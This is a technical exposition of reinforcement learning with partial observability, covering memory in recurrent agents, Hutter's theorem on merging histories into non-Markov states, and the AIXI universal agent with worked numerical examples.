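Training adjusts f together with the policy. In 2015, Hausknecht and Stone added an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, to a program that learned Atari games by Q-learning. The modified program received one frame at a time and played about as well as the original, which received several recent frames, but it had no systematic advantage over it. Subramanian and colleagues note that such networks do well on benchmarks but lack guarantees on how close they come to the best policy. *Approximate information state based convergence analysis of recurrent Q-learning* (2023) uses their framework to study when the learning converges.

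Researchers also give the network a window of recent observations or use a *transformer*, which stores many earlier steps and calculates how relevant each is to the current decision.

Windows work if everything relevant is recent. In experiments with long delays, *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces* (2025) found that a running average of past observations, with less weight on older ones, did better than a window. Long windows made the networks too large and learning difficult. *Beyond Sliding Windows* (2025) keeps the number of stored observations fixed but lets the agent learn which one to discard. In the corridor, such an agent could keep just the signal and the current observation. The paper also points out that in the T-maze where the agent has to fetch the signal first, a window long enough for the best policy may be too short during learning, when the agent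 wanders before reaching the junction.

### Does the memory have to be trained?

Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, compared ordinary recurrent networks with "frozen" ones, whose recurrent parts kept their random starting weights while training changed only the layers around them. The experiments used two types of memory. A linear recurrent unit (LRU) shrinks each part of its memory by a fixed factor at every step, then takes in the new input. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) calculates at each step how much of its old memory to replace.

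In the recall task, the agent saw one bit, waited, and then had to report it. Wang and colleagues trained five agents of each type at each delay, for 10 million steps, and tested each in ten episodes. They also tested the two types on three sets of other partially observed tasks:

| Test | LRU, trained | LRU, frozen | GRU, trained | GRU, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest delay up to which recall was perfect, in steps | 512 | 256 | 128 | 128 |
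| Average return on 18 small games and control tasks | 0.458 | 0.464 | about 0.44 | 0.386 |
| Average return on 7 simulated robot tasks | 831.9 | 791.8 | 842.8 | 772.9 |
| Average return on 4 games seen as images | 0.624 | 0.694 | 0.676 | 0.643 |

Much of the learning therefore seems to be in how to read the memory rather than what to store in it. Training the layers that follow each recurrent unit also raised the frozen LRU's score from 0.392 to 0.464 on the 18 small tasks.

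The shrinking factor limits how long an LRU can remember. With a factor of 0.99, about 8% of a signal is left after 256 steps, and with 0.9, almost none is left. With a factor of exactly 1, one number in memory could track the lead in the tiger problem by adding 1 for each growl from the left and subtracting 1 for each growl from the right. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) develops a theory of how linear networks track hidden states.

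Random memories are not always enough, though. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents with frozen networks failed at several counting tasks. Their own tests do not include transformers. They also used five agents per delay, so the difference between 256 and 512 steps is weak evidence.

### Remembering and replacing

*Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* compared an LSTM, a transformer and two more structured memories on tasks where old information becomes wrong. One task was the Endless T-Maze, where the researchers varied the number and length of the corridors.

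In another task, the agent has to reach a cube of a given colour on a grid. It always sees where the cubes are but sees their colours only at certain moments, and cubes other than the target sometimes jump to new places. In the easiest version there is only one cube, so the agent never has to overwrite anything in its memory. In the hardest, the agent sees the new positions after a jump but not the colours, so it has to work out which cube moved.

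The LSTM adapted best. The structured memories succeeded only under narrow conditions, and the transformer often failed once the task required more than simple recall. The paper attributes the LSTM's advantage to its *forget gate*, a part of the network that learns when to erase stored information. The transformer had no explicit mechanism for discarding old information.

*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) also found that agents that have to carry out new tasks without further training performed worse with a transformer than with a GRU. But such rankings depend on what the comparison holds equal. In *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025), the LRU had the best overall return when all the networks had equally large memories. According to the paper, the order could change if they instead had the same number of parameters or training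 time.

### Failure to remember and failure to assign credit

An agent that turns the wrong way at the junction may have lost the signal, or it may still have the signal in memory but not have learned how to use it. A related difficulty is *credit assignment*, working out which earlier actions led to a reward.

Ni and colleagues designed tasks that separate memory from credit assignment. In the corridor, the signal is far in the past, but the reward comes immediately after the turn, so only memory is difficult. The opposite case would be a switch that the agent can set only at the start, with a lamp that shows its position throughout and a reward that comes 1,000 cycles later. The agent needs no memory to see how the switch is set, but it has to connect the reward with an action it took long before. Ni and colleagues found that transformers improved memory but not long-term credit assignment.

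Training a memory involves a similar problem inside the network, which must learn to store the signal early to prevent an error much later. In a recurrent network, the correction has to pass back through every step in between, while a transformer has a direct connection to the earlier step. *Memo* (2025) tested this in a very long T-maze. The recurrent version learned less reliably than the one with direct connections and never kept a perfect average reward for three consecutive checkpoints.

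Errors in credit assignment are easiest to measure in an MDP, where the correct value depends only on the current state. Any change that earlier observations make to the network's estimate is therefore an error. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* used this to study why adding memory can reduce an agent's reward even when the current observation is sufficient. One possible cause is that the network spreads value over earlier observations that had nothing to do with the reward, although the paper does not claim to have proved this. Its experiments on POMDPs gave similar results, but earlier observations may matter there, so it is hard to tell how much of their influence is a mistake.

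## Can histories be merged into states that are not Markov?

No finite POMDP can represent the opponent who guesses the side that the agent has played more often. But to win, the agent only needs to know which side the opponent will guess next, so a feature map could sort all histories into two states, "will guess heads" and "will guess tails".

These states are not Markov. Suppose the opponent will guess heads and the agent plays tails. If heads was ahead by 100, the opponent will guess heads again, but if the two sides were level, it will guess tails next. The map therefore fails the self-prediction condition for a sufficient summary. Yet each action has the same value for all histories in a state. With γ = 0.9, that value is 10 for playing the side that the opponent won't guess and 9 for playing the other side.

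In 2014, Hutter proved that an agent can merge histories into states that are not Markov and still plan as if they were, provided that any two histories in the same state have nearly the same Q* for every action.

### The surrogate MDP

To treat the merged states as an MDP, we need one set of transition probabilities for each state and action, although the histories in a state may have different ones. Hutter takes a weighted average. Let B(h|s,a) be the weight of history h for state s and action a. The weights are at least 0, add up to 1 for each s and a, and are positive only for histories that φ assigns to s. The *surrogate MDP* then has the probabilities

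p(s′,r|s,a) = the sum, over all histories h in s, of B(h|s,a) · μ(s′,r|ha)

where μ(s′,r|ha) is the probability that the agent receives reward r and its new history falls in state s′. Histories of different lengths can share a state, so the weights cover all lengths at once.

If the states are Markov, every history in s has the same probabilities, so the weights make no difference. Otherwise the surrogate depends on B and describes a process that the agent never faces. In the guessing game, the surrogate might move from "will guess heads" to "will guess tails" with probability 1/2 when the agent plays tails, although the real move is determined by the lead.

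Since the surrogate is a finite MDP, a computer can solve its Bellman equations. The solution gives the values q*(s,a) and v*(s). After history h, the agent takes the surrogate's best action in state φ(h).

### Why similar values are enough

Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that, for every action, Q* differs by at most ε between any two histories in the same state. Hutter's theorem states that the surrogate's best policy then loses at most

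2ε / (1 − γ)²

in the real environment, after any history and for any weights B. The proof has five steps:

1. Let δ be the largest difference between q*(s,a) and Q*(h,a) over all actions and all histories h in s. Then v*(s) and V*(h) also differ by at most δ, because each is a maximum over the same actions.
2. For one s and a, average the Bellman equation for Q*(h,a) over the histories in s, using the weights B. The next reward and next state now have exactly the surrogate's probabilities. Only the values of the next state can differ, by at most δ, and they are discounted by γ. So the average of Q*(h,a) is within γδ of q*(s,a).
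3. Because Q* varies by at most ε within the state, each Q*(h,a) is within ε of this average. Therefore δ ≤ γδ + ε, which gives δ ≤ ε/(1−γ).
4. Let a be the surrogate's best action in s, so that q*(s,a) = v*(s). Going from V*(h) to v*(s) and from q*(s,a) back to Q*(h,a) costs at most ε/(1−γ) each time. So a is at most 2ε/(1−γ) worse than the best action after h.
5. The agent may lose this much in every cycle, and discounting makes the total at most 1/(1−γ) times as large.

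Matching the two Bellman equations history by history would require the Markov property. Step 2 matches them only on average, and step 3 extends the match to individual histories, because their values are similar.

If ε is 0, the surrogate's best policy is optimal. Otherwise the guarantee weakens quickly as the agent looks further ahead. For ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 0.2 out of a possible 10. For γ = 0.99 it is at most 20 out of a possible 100, and for γ = 0.999 the bound on the loss exceeds the highest possible value.

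### An example with four observations

Hutter illustrates the theorem with an environment that has four observations and only one action, so the only question is whether the surrogate has the right values. For γ = 1/2, the numbers are:

| Observation | Next observation | Next reward | Value | Merged state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 01 or 10, with probability 1/2 each | 1/6 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 10 | 01 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
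| 01 | 00 or 11, with probability 1/2 each | 5/6 | 4/3 | 1 |
| 11 | 00 | 1 | 4/3 | 1 |

The map keeps only the last digit of the observation. State 0 is followed by state 0 half the time if the observation was 00, but never if it was 10, so the merged process is not even approximately Markov. The expected rewards also differ between the two observations, so the map fails both conditions for a sufficient summary.

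The values are equal because two differences cancel. Observation 00 gives 1/6 more reward than 10 but leads to state 1 half as often. State 1 is worth 2/3 more than state 0, so with γ = 1/2 the lower chance of reaching it reduces the value of 00 by ½ · ½ · 2/3 = 1/6.

For the same reason, the weights make no difference. If 00 has weight b in state 0 and 10 has weight 1 − b, the surrogate's average reward is b/6 and it stays in state 0 with probability b/2:

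v(0) = b/6 + ½ · [b/2 · v(0) + (1 − b/2) · v(1)]

With v(0) = 2/3 and v(1) = 4/3, the right-hand side is b/6 + 2/3 − b/6, which equals 2/3 for every b. The equation for state 1 also holds for every b.

### Sharing a best action is not enough

An agent doesn't need to know values to act well, only which action is best. So it may seem that we could merge all histories that have the same best action. Hutter shows with two observations and two actions, α and β, that this can fail:

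| Observation | Reward for α | Reward for β |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

Action α always leads to observation 0, and β leads to each observation with probability 1/2. When γ = 0, only the next reward counts, so α is best after either observation.

Now suppose all histories are merged into a single state, and the agent tries each action many times in a row. While it repeats α, it almost always observes 0, so its average reward is 1/6. While it repeats β, it observes 0 and 1 equally often, and its average reward is 1/4. The surrogate therefore ranks β above α, although β is the wrong action after either observation.

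The weights cause this error because they differ between the actions. Nearly all the data on α come from the observation where both actions give low rewards. With the same weights for both actions, α would have the higher value. But the theorem has to cover all weights, since the agent's own behaviour determines them. The theorem does not apply here because α is worth 1/6 after one observation and 1 after the other. The example works for every γ below 2/5, and Hutter states that other examples cover the remaining values of γ.

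Histories can be merged safely if they share a best action and have exactly the same V*, even if the values of their other actions differ. Hutter proved this but left open whether it is enough for V* to be nearly the same. Majeed and Hutter (2021), in *Reducing Planning Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Abstractions*, report that Leike soon found a counterexample. An action can be almost as good as the best one after some histories in a state and terrible after others. A small error in the surrogate may then lead the agent to take this action after every history in the state.

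Their remedy is to merge histories only if they also share the same set of nearly best actions. An action chosen using the surrogate may still not be the best one, but it will be nearly best after every history in the state.

| What the histories in a state have in common | Loss under the surrogate's best policy |
|---|---|
| A best action | No guarantee |
| A best action and exactly the same V* | 0 |
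| A best action, and V* to within ε | No guarantee |
| A best action, V* to within ε, and the set of nearly best actions | At most (1 + 3γ)ε/(1−γ)² |
| Q* of every action to within ε | At most 2ε/(1−γ)² |

### A limit on the number of states

The theorem suggests a way to build a map for any environment: round Q*(h,a) down to a multiple of ε for each action, and let the list of rounded values be the state. Hutter calls this *extreme state aggregation*. Values lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so each action has about 1/(ε(1−γ)) possible rounded values. To keep the loss below a chosen limit L, we need ε = L(1−γ)²/2. With A actions, the number of states is then at most about

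(2 / (L · (1−γ)³))ᴬ

(Hutter's own bound has a 3 in place of the 2.) The bound holds for every environment, however many observations or hidden states it has. If the agent's camera gets a higher resolution, a Markov state that predicts the next image may need more detail, but this bound stays the same.

However, the bound grows exponentially with the number of actions. For γ = 0.9 and L = 0.1, which is 1% of the highest possible value, the bound is 400 million states for two actions and 1.6 × 10¹⁷ for four.

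### Splitting actions into binary choices

Majeed and Hutter (2020), in *Exact Reduction of Huge Action Spaces in General Reinforcement Learning*, remove the number of actions from the exponent by letting the agent choose each action one bit at a time. With 16 actions, each action is a four-bit code. On a game controller, for example, the first bit might mean left or right and the second up or down. After each of the first three bits, the agent receives its last observation again and a reward of 0. After the fourth, the environment carries out the action and returns a real observation and reward.

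For codes of d bits, the discount per bit is λ = γ^(1/d), so a complete action is still discounted by γ. Majeed and Hutter prove that a nearly optimal policy for the split environment is also nearly optimal for the original one. At each step the agent has only two options, and the value of each is the discounted value of the best action that it leaves open. The state therefore needs only two rounded values, and the exponent falls from A to 2. In return, the agent has to look about d times as many steps ahead. The bound becomes

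4 · (d + 1 − γ)⁶ / (γ² · L² · (1−γ)⁶)

where d is the logarithm of the number of actions to base 2, rounded up.

The second map by Majeed and Hutter, which uses V* and the set of nearly best actions, needs at most (1 + 3γ) · A · 2ᴬ⁻¹ / (L · (1−γ)³) states. The exponential part comes from listing which of the other actions are nearly best. Splitting the actions reduces this bound to

16 · (d + 1 − γ)³ / (γ · L · (1−γ)³)

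For γ = 0.9 and a loss of at most 1% of the highest possible value, the four bounds compare as follows:

| Actions | States from Q* | From Q*, with split actions | From V* and nearly best actions | From V* and nearly best actions, with split actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 4.2 × 10¹⁰ | 1.2 × 10⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁶ |
| 16 | 6.6 × 10⁶⁸ | 2.3 × 10¹² | 1.9 × 10¹⁰ | 1.2 × 10⁷ |
| 1,024 | about 10⁴⁴⁰⁴ | 5.2 × 10¹⁴ | 3.4 × 10³¹⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁸ |

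Even the smallest of these numbers is large for an agent that has to visit each state many times, and the numbers grow quickly with the horizon. For γ = 0.99, the 1.8 × 10⁸ in the last row becomes about 1.6 × 10¹⁰. Majeed and Hutter (2020) concede that their bound is huge for any reasonable γ and error. But these are worst cases, and a particular environment may need far fewer states, as the guessing game does with two.

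### The map depends on values the agent does not know

A more serious problem is that the map is built from Q*. Hutter points out that an agent that knew Q* could take the action with the highest value, without needing the map or the surrogate. The bound proves that every environment has a map with a limited number of states, but it doesn't identify that map. A map with few states also isn't necessarily easy to compute. To decide between the two states of the guessing game, the agent still has to know the lead.

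By Hutter's theorem, a learner that chooses from a list of candidate maps can use any map that represents Q* well, whether or not its states are Markov. The code-length criterion in feature reinforcement learning favours maps whose states are close to Markov, which is stricter than necessary.

The learner still has to recognise such a map. It can't do so from a surrogate alone, because the surrogate's Bellman equations have an exact solution for any map, even one that puts every history in the same state. Hutter proposes comparing two maps by combining them into a finer one, whose state is the pair of their states. If the values and best actions of the finer map's surrogate depend only on the first map's state, the learner loses nothing by using the first map alone instead of the pair.

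With unlimited data and a suitable list that includes an exact map, a search based on such comparisons finds an exact map with as few states as possible. With limited data, it would also need statistical tests, a penalty for complex maps and a good way to explore. Hutter only sketches this part, and wrote in 2014 that nobody had developed an algorithm with guarantees for learning such maps. The closest algorithms choose among maps and assume that at least one is Markov. He thought that their proofs could mostly do without this assumption, but the algorithms maximize average reward, whereas his theorems are about discounted reward.

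Once the agent has a map, it can learn a surrogate by dividing the number of times that action a in state s led to reward r and state s′ by the number of times it took a in s. Hutter shows that this fraction approaches p(s′,r|s,a) under weak conditions. For example, it is enough that the law of large numbers holds for these counts and that the agent keeps taking a in s in a share of cycles that does not shrink to zero. The weights B then reflect which histories the agent was in when it took each action. If the agent changes its behaviour, it gets a different surrogate, but every surrogate leads to a good policy if the map represents Q* well.

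### When Q-learning still converges

Q-learning estimates values without building a surrogate, and people have often applied it to problems that aren't MDPs. Sometimes it works, and Hutter suggested that his theorems might explain why. Majeed (2021), in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, presents a convergence proof based on his earlier work with Hutter from 2018. The estimates approach Q* under these conditions:

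- All histories in a state have exactly the same Q* for each action.
- The agent can reach every state from every other state, whatever policy it follows.
- The rewards are bounded, and the step sizes shrink at the rate that Q-learning requires in an MDP.

In an MDP, a Q-learning update moves the estimate, on average, towards a target that depends on the current estimates, the state and the action. Replacing every estimate with its target brings the estimates closer to the true values by a factor of γ. In Majeed's setting, the average target also depends on the history, so the same state and action can have a different target each time. But Q* solves the Bellman equation after every history, so replacing the estimates with their targets brings them closer to the same values by the same factor, whatever the history. The order in which the histories occur therefore doesn't matter.

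The first condition is also necessary, because if two histories in a state have different values, no single estimate can equal both. Li, Walsh and Littman had earlier covered the case where the states come from merging those of a finite MDP. Majeed's proof also holds for environments that have infinitely many hidden states or change over time.

He tested it on two examples. The first was Hutter's environment with four observations, this time with γ = 0.9. In the second, the agent enters one of two keys in each cycle. The three states are "last key accepted", "one rejection" and "two or more rejections in a row", and the right key depends on the state. The environment accepts the right key with a probability equal to the share of keys it has accepted so far, or 0.01 if that share is lower, so the chance of moving between states depends on the whole history. Q-learning's estimates, averaged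 over 40 runs in the first example and 50 in the second, approached the correct values in both.

The second example is contrived, though. Majeed chose rewards that depend on the history so as to cancel the history's effect on the values. In the state "last key accepted", the reward for the right key is 3 − γ − 2γp, where p is the current chance of acceptance. A higher p makes the next state better and the reward lower by the same amount. The experiment confirms the theorem but does not show how often natural problems meet the first condition. The second condition excludes traps, since the agent must be able to get back to every state.

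### Regret when the agent's memory is limited

Hutter's maps can use the complete history, but a practical agent has limited memory. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2021) studies an agent whose next state depends only on its current state, its action and the new observation. Such an agent could not use the two-state map for the guessing game, because the next guess depends on a lead that neither the state nor the observation contains.

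The designer supplies the states, the rule for updating them and the reward function. The agent runs a version of Q-learning that uses optimistic estimates for actions it has rarely tried. Its discount factor rises towards 1 over time. Dong and colleagues do not assume that the environment is Markov or that it ever restarts.

They bound the agent's regret relative to a class of policies instead of the best policy of all, because in a complex environment it could take forever to find out how good the best policy is. Their measure of this difficulty is the *averaging time* of a policy, the smallest τ for which

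| expected average reward over T cycles after h − long-run average reward | ≤ τ/T

for every history h and every T. If τ is 100, the expected average over 10,000 cycles is within 0.01 of the long-run average, wherever the policy starts.

According to Dong and colleagues, the time the agent needs to approach its final performance grows only polynomially with the complexity of its state representation and with the averaging time of the best policy it can represent. It doesn't depend on the complexity of the environment, whereas the bound for UCRL2 grows with the number of states in the environment. The agent's eventual loss per cycle is at most a constant times the *distortion*, which measures the error from predicting the best discounted values with the agent's state instead of the history. The distortion plays a similar role to ε in Hutter's theorem. Dong and colleagues claim to be the first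 to prove that an algorithm reaches this level of performance in a tractable amount of time.

In their main example, the agent runs a service station with room for one customer. Each customer pays $1 on arrival. Fast service costs $0.50 and takes one step, while slow service is free and finishes with probability 1/2 in each step. New customers arrive less often if any of the last dozen had to wait long. The agent's state records only whether a customer is present, not the station's reputation.

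The best policy always uses fast service and earns $0.50 per step. Two simpler agents start with slow service and never switch permanently. One estimates the arrival rate and assumes it is fixed. The other occasionally tries fast service to see whether profits rise, but serving a few of a dozen customers quickly probably doesn't change the longest wait. In simulations averaged over 200 runs, the Q-learning agent eventually learned that its choices affect future arrivals, and it earned more than the others.

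Dong and colleagues stress that they designed this agent for mathematical analysis, not for the best possible performance. Their guarantee also requires a policy to reach the same long-run average wherever it starts, because the averaging time has to hold after every history. In the example with the two doors, the average depends on which door the agent has opened, so no policy has a finite averaging time.

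## How does a universal agent learn and act in an unknown environment?

A feature map makes histories comparable by discarding parts of them. A Bayesian agent can keep the whole history, because it learns by checking how well candidate environments predicted that history. Hutter's AIXI is a Bayesian agent whose candidates include every environment that a program can simulate. It chooses the actions that are best for the weighted average of these environments.

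### From candidates to a mixture

The construction starts with a countable class of candidates, which means that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each candidate ν has a prior weight w(ν) above 0, and the weights add up to at most 1. The mixture ξ then gives a whole sequence of percepts the probability

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = the sum, over all candidates ν, of w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

where ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) is the product of the probabilities that ν gives to each percept in turn. This is the mixture that the thermostat used, written for many cycles at once. Dividing its value for t cycles by its value for t − 1 cycles gives the prediction for the latest percept, with the weights already updated by Bayes' rule.

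The double bar separates the percepts the environment produces from the actions the agent feeds into it. A candidate environment gives the probabilities of percepts for any given actions, but not the probabilities of the actions themselves. Leike stresses that an environment is therefore not a joint distribution over actions and percepts. The weights can change only when a percept arrives, not when the agent acts.

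Suppose an agent can pull lever a or lever b. Lever b always gives a reward of 0.6. Lever a gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 in environment G (good) and 0.2 in environment B (bad), and otherwise gives 0. The agent assigns each environment a weight of 1/2, so the expected reward from pulling a is 0.55.

Suppose the candidates also specified how the agent acts, for example that it pulls a with probability 0.8 in G and 0.2 in B. If the agent treated its own choice as evidence, deciding to pull a would raise the weight of G from 0.5 to 0.8. The expected reward from a would rise to 0.76, which is more than the reward from b, before the lever had produced any reward. The agent's decision to pull a would then be a reason to pull a.

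### How planning leads to exploration

Let the agent make two pulls in the same environment and add up the rewards. If it looked only at the next reward, it would pull b, because 0.6 is more than 0.55. Expectimax under ξ compares complete plans instead:

| Plan | Expected total in G | Expected total in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| b twice | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| a twice | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Each lever once, in a fixed order | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.15 |
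| a first, then a again if it paid, otherwise b | 1.77 | 0.72 | 1.245 |

The last plan is the best because the first pull of a provides information. If a pays 1, the weight of G rises to 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82, and the expected reward from another pull of a becomes 0.77. If a pays nothing, the weight of G falls to 0.11 and a is worth only 0.28, so the agent switches to b. The total is

0.55 + 0.55 · 0.773 + 0.45 · 0.6 = 1.245

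Pulling a in the first cycle lowers expected reward by 0.05 in that cycle and raises it by 0.095 in the second. The agent explores without a separate exploration rule because its planner updates the weights along every imagined future, so the value of pulling a includes the better choice the agent will make afterwards. A planner that kept the weights at 1/2 while planning would value a at 0.55 in every cycle and never try it.

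How much the agent explores depends on its weights and on how much time it has left. With two pulls left, it tries a if the weight of G is above 0.457. With one pull left, it has no time to use what it would learn, so the weight has to be above 0.571.

An agent that knew which environment it was in would earn 1.8 in G and 1.2 in B, or 1.5 on average. The best plan for the mixture can't be worth more than this average, because the agent has to use the same plan in both environments until a percept distinguishes them. Leike proves this bound for mixtures in general.

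The agent could also plan a response to every possible history before the first cycle. It would take the same actions if it instead updated its weights and planned again in each cycle, provided that its discounting is consistent over time.

### The universal prior

So far, the designer has to choose the candidates and their weights. Hutter takes both from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which uses programs for a universal computer, a machine that can run any program. A program's weight is the probability of producing it by flipping a fair coin for each bit. A program of ℓ bits therefore has weight 2^(−ℓ), which is about one in a thousand for 10 bits and about one in a million for 20. The programming language ensures that no complete program is the beginning of another one, so the weights of all programs add up to at most 1.

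This prior combines two old principles. Epicurus advised keeping every hypothesis that fits the observations, and Occam's razor favours the simplest one. The universal prior keeps them all but gives simpler ones more weight. It measures simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity* K(ν), the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. Leike uses the weights 2^(−K(ν)) and cites a proof that adding up the weights of individual programs gives the same mixture.

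The prior matters most when candidates fit the past equally well. Suppose a lever has given a reward of 1 in every cycle so far. The shortest program for "it always gives 1" has 100 bits, and the shortest for "it gives 1 until cycle 1,000 and then stops" has 115 bits. Both predict the same rewards before cycle 1,001, so until then Bayes' rule leaves their relative weights unchanged, and the agent gives the simpler candidate 2¹⁵, or 32,768, times as much weight as the other.

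The programs are deterministic, but Hutter points out that this doesn't exclude random environments, since a random environment is a mixture of deterministic ones. For example, three pulls of a lever that gives a reward half the time have eight possible outcomes. Eight equally weighted programs, one for each outcome, give the same probabilities as the lever.

AIXI's class of environments also contains semimeasures, whose probabilities may add up to less than 1, because no algorithm can remove all the programs that stop producing percepts. A computer can approximate the probability of a given percept by running more and more programs for longer and adding up the weights of those that have produced it. This sum approaches the correct probability from below, but the computer can never determine how much is still missing. The class contains every environment whose probabilities a computer can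 approximate this way.

The weights also depend on the programming language. If a translator of c bits converts programs from one language into another, changing the language can reduce a program's weight by a factor of at most 2ᶜ. Hutter considers this a minor detail, and for prediction the effect disappears in the long run. But Leike later showed that a bad choice of language can permanently ruin AIXI's behaviour.

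### The AIXI equation

Hutter has written a simple version of the agent in one line. For an agent that lives for m cycles, the action in cycle k is

aₖ = argmax(aₖ) ∑(eₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) ∑(eₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) ∑(eₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · ∑(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The brackets after each symbol show what it ranges over. The last sum covers all programs q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = e₁…eₘ. The equation is easiest to read from right to left:

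| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| U(q, a₁…aₘ) = e₁…eₘ | The universal computer U runs program q on a complete sequence of actions, and q must output exactly these percepts. Up to cycle k − 1 the actions and percepts are real, and from then on they are imagined. |
| ∑(q) 2^(−ℓ(q)) | Adds up the weights of all programs that pass this test. The result is the mixture's probability for the sequence. |
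| [rₖ + … + rₘ] | The total reward from now until the end of the agent's life, if this sequence occurs |
| ∑(eₖ), …, ∑(eₘ) | Averages over the percepts that might follow each action |
| max(aₖ₊₁), …, max(aₘ) | Chooses the best later action, given the percepts that would have arrived by then |
| argmax(aₖ) | Selects the action to take now |

AIXI learns by eliminating programs from the sum in its equation, without a separate learning step. A program that gets even one past percept wrong drops out, and the remaining programs keep their original weights. Bayes' rule would also divide these weights by the same number, but Hutter leaves this out because it doesn't affect which action is best.

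The sums and maxima must alternate because each later action may depend on earlier percepts. If the agent had to fix all its actions in advance, its best plan with the two levers would be to pull b twice and earn 1.2.

The designer still has to choose the computer U, the sets of actions and percepts, and the lifetime (or a discount, in Leike's version). The equation doesn't refer to any particular task. It is a definition, not an algorithm, because no computer can evaluate the sum over all programs exactly.

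### What the agent learns to predict

If the true environment μ is among the candidates, the mixture can't be badly wrong very often. Suppose μ is deterministic and starts with a weight of 2^(−20). Whenever the mixture gives the actual percept probability p, Bayes' rule divides the weight of μ by p. No weight can exceed 1, so the product of all these probabilities never falls below 2^(−20). The mixture can therefore give the actual percept a probability of 1/2 or less at most 20 times, however long the agent runs.

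Solomonoff proved a similar result for random sequences of bits. The expected squared differences between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones add up, over an infinite sequence, to at most

½ · ln 2 · K(μ)

apart from a constant. If the shortest program for μ has 1,000 bits, this is about 350. The differences must shrink to zero, because otherwise the sum would be infinite. Hutter reports that the sum is also finite when an agent acts on the environment. The proof is the same, since the actions enter only as conditions.

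For an agent, the more useful question is whether it can predict its own rewards. Leike proves that, for any policy π and any candidate μ,

Vξ(hₜ) − Vμ(hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞

with probability 1. Both terms are values of the policy π, Vξ in the mixture and Vμ in the true environment, and the history comes from following π in μ. The agent therefore eventually knows how much reward its own behaviour will bring. It doesn't even need to average over candidates for this. Leike proves the same for an agent that always relies on the single candidate with the shortest combined description, counting the bits for the candidate and the bits for the percepts when the candidate is used to encode them.

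However, the theorem says nothing about actions that the agent doesn't take. Suppose the agent pulls the two levers forever, with γ = 0.9, and gives G a weight of only 0.1. Pulling b forever is worth 0.6 · 10 = 6. Pulling a first has an expected reward of 0.27. Even if this one pull revealed the environment with certainty, the agent could expect at most 0.1 · 0.9 + 0.9 · 0.6 = 0.63 per cycle afterwards, and the total would be

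0.27 + 0.9 · 0.63 · 10 = 5.94

So the agent pulls b. Since b gives the same reward in both environments, the weights don't change, and the agent pulls b again in every later cycle. If the true environment is G, the agent correctly predicts that this policy has value 6. But it estimates the value of pulling a forever at 2.7, when the true value is 9, and it will never receive evidence that corrects this estimate.

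The agent reasons correctly here, because b is the best choice under these weights. Hutter recognized early on that accurate predictions would not be enough to prove that AIXI eventually behaves like an agent that knows μ.

### A measure of intelligence

The mixture can also rank agents. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), write the formal version for a policy π after history h as

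Υ(π|h) = the sum, over all candidates ν, of w(ν|h) · Vν(h)

where Vν is the value of π in ν. Before the first cycle, w(ν|h) is just the prior weight. With the universal prior, simple environments count the most. Doing well in an environment with a 10-bit program adds 1,024 times as much to the score as doing equally well in one with a 20-bit program.

This weighted average equals the policy's value in the mixture ξ. In the two-pull example, the last column of the table gives each plan's intelligence relative to a class of only two environments. AIXI has the highest value in ξ by definition, so it also has the highest possible intelligence by this measure.

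Hutter had earlier proposed a stricter comparison, which ranks one policy at least as high as another only if the first policy's expected reward under ξ is at least as high after every possible history. AIXI is at the top of both rankings, but a policy that acts badly after histories it never produces can be at the top only under the Legg-Hutter score, which is measured from the start.

AIXI's top score is weak evidence that it is intelligent in the ordinary sense, because the measure and the agent use the same weights. With a different prior, a different agent would score highest. Leike concludes that the measure is entirely subjective. Independent evidence would have to show that AIXI has the abilities people associate with intelligence. Hutter argues that most of these abilities should emerge from maximizing reward. For example, AIXI contains no rules of logic, but it should learn to reason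 logically if this increases its reward. He conceded in 2012 that most of these claims had yet to be addressed.

### Predicting its own behaviour

AIXI searches through all its possible futures, takes one action and then starts the search again. Catt and colleagues consider this wasteful and designed Self-AIXI, an agent that learns how it tends to act instead of planning.

Self-AIXI keeps the mixture ξ over environments and adds a mixture ζ over policies. ζ predicts the agent's next action by averaging the predictions of many candidate policies. After the agent acts, Bayes' rule updates the weight of each policy:

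ω(π|hae) = ω(π|h) · π(a|h) / ζ(a|h)

Here, actions do count as evidence, but only about the agent. The weights of the environments still change only with percepts.

For each possible action a, Self-AIXI calculates the expected reward in ξ if it takes a now and then behaves as ζ predicts. It takes the action with the highest value. This requires only one maximization, whereas AIXI needs one for every future cycle. Each choice is at least as good as acting as ζ predicts, and the agent then updates ζ on that choice, so its improvements gradually become part of its predictions.

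This makes the value of information depend on what the agent expects to do with it. Suppose the agent plays many rounds of two pulls, and chance decides anew before each round whether the environment is G or B. If ζ predicts that the second pull will be a coin flip, starting with a is worth

0.55 + ½ · 0.55 + ½ · 0.6 = 1.125

and starting with b is worth 1.175. The agent starts with b, and then pulls b again because 0.6 is more than 0.55. ζ soon learns that b follows b, which raises the value of starting with b to 1.2. But the agent never finds out that it would choose well after pulling a, so it may continue to predict a coin flip there and miss the better plan worth 1.245.

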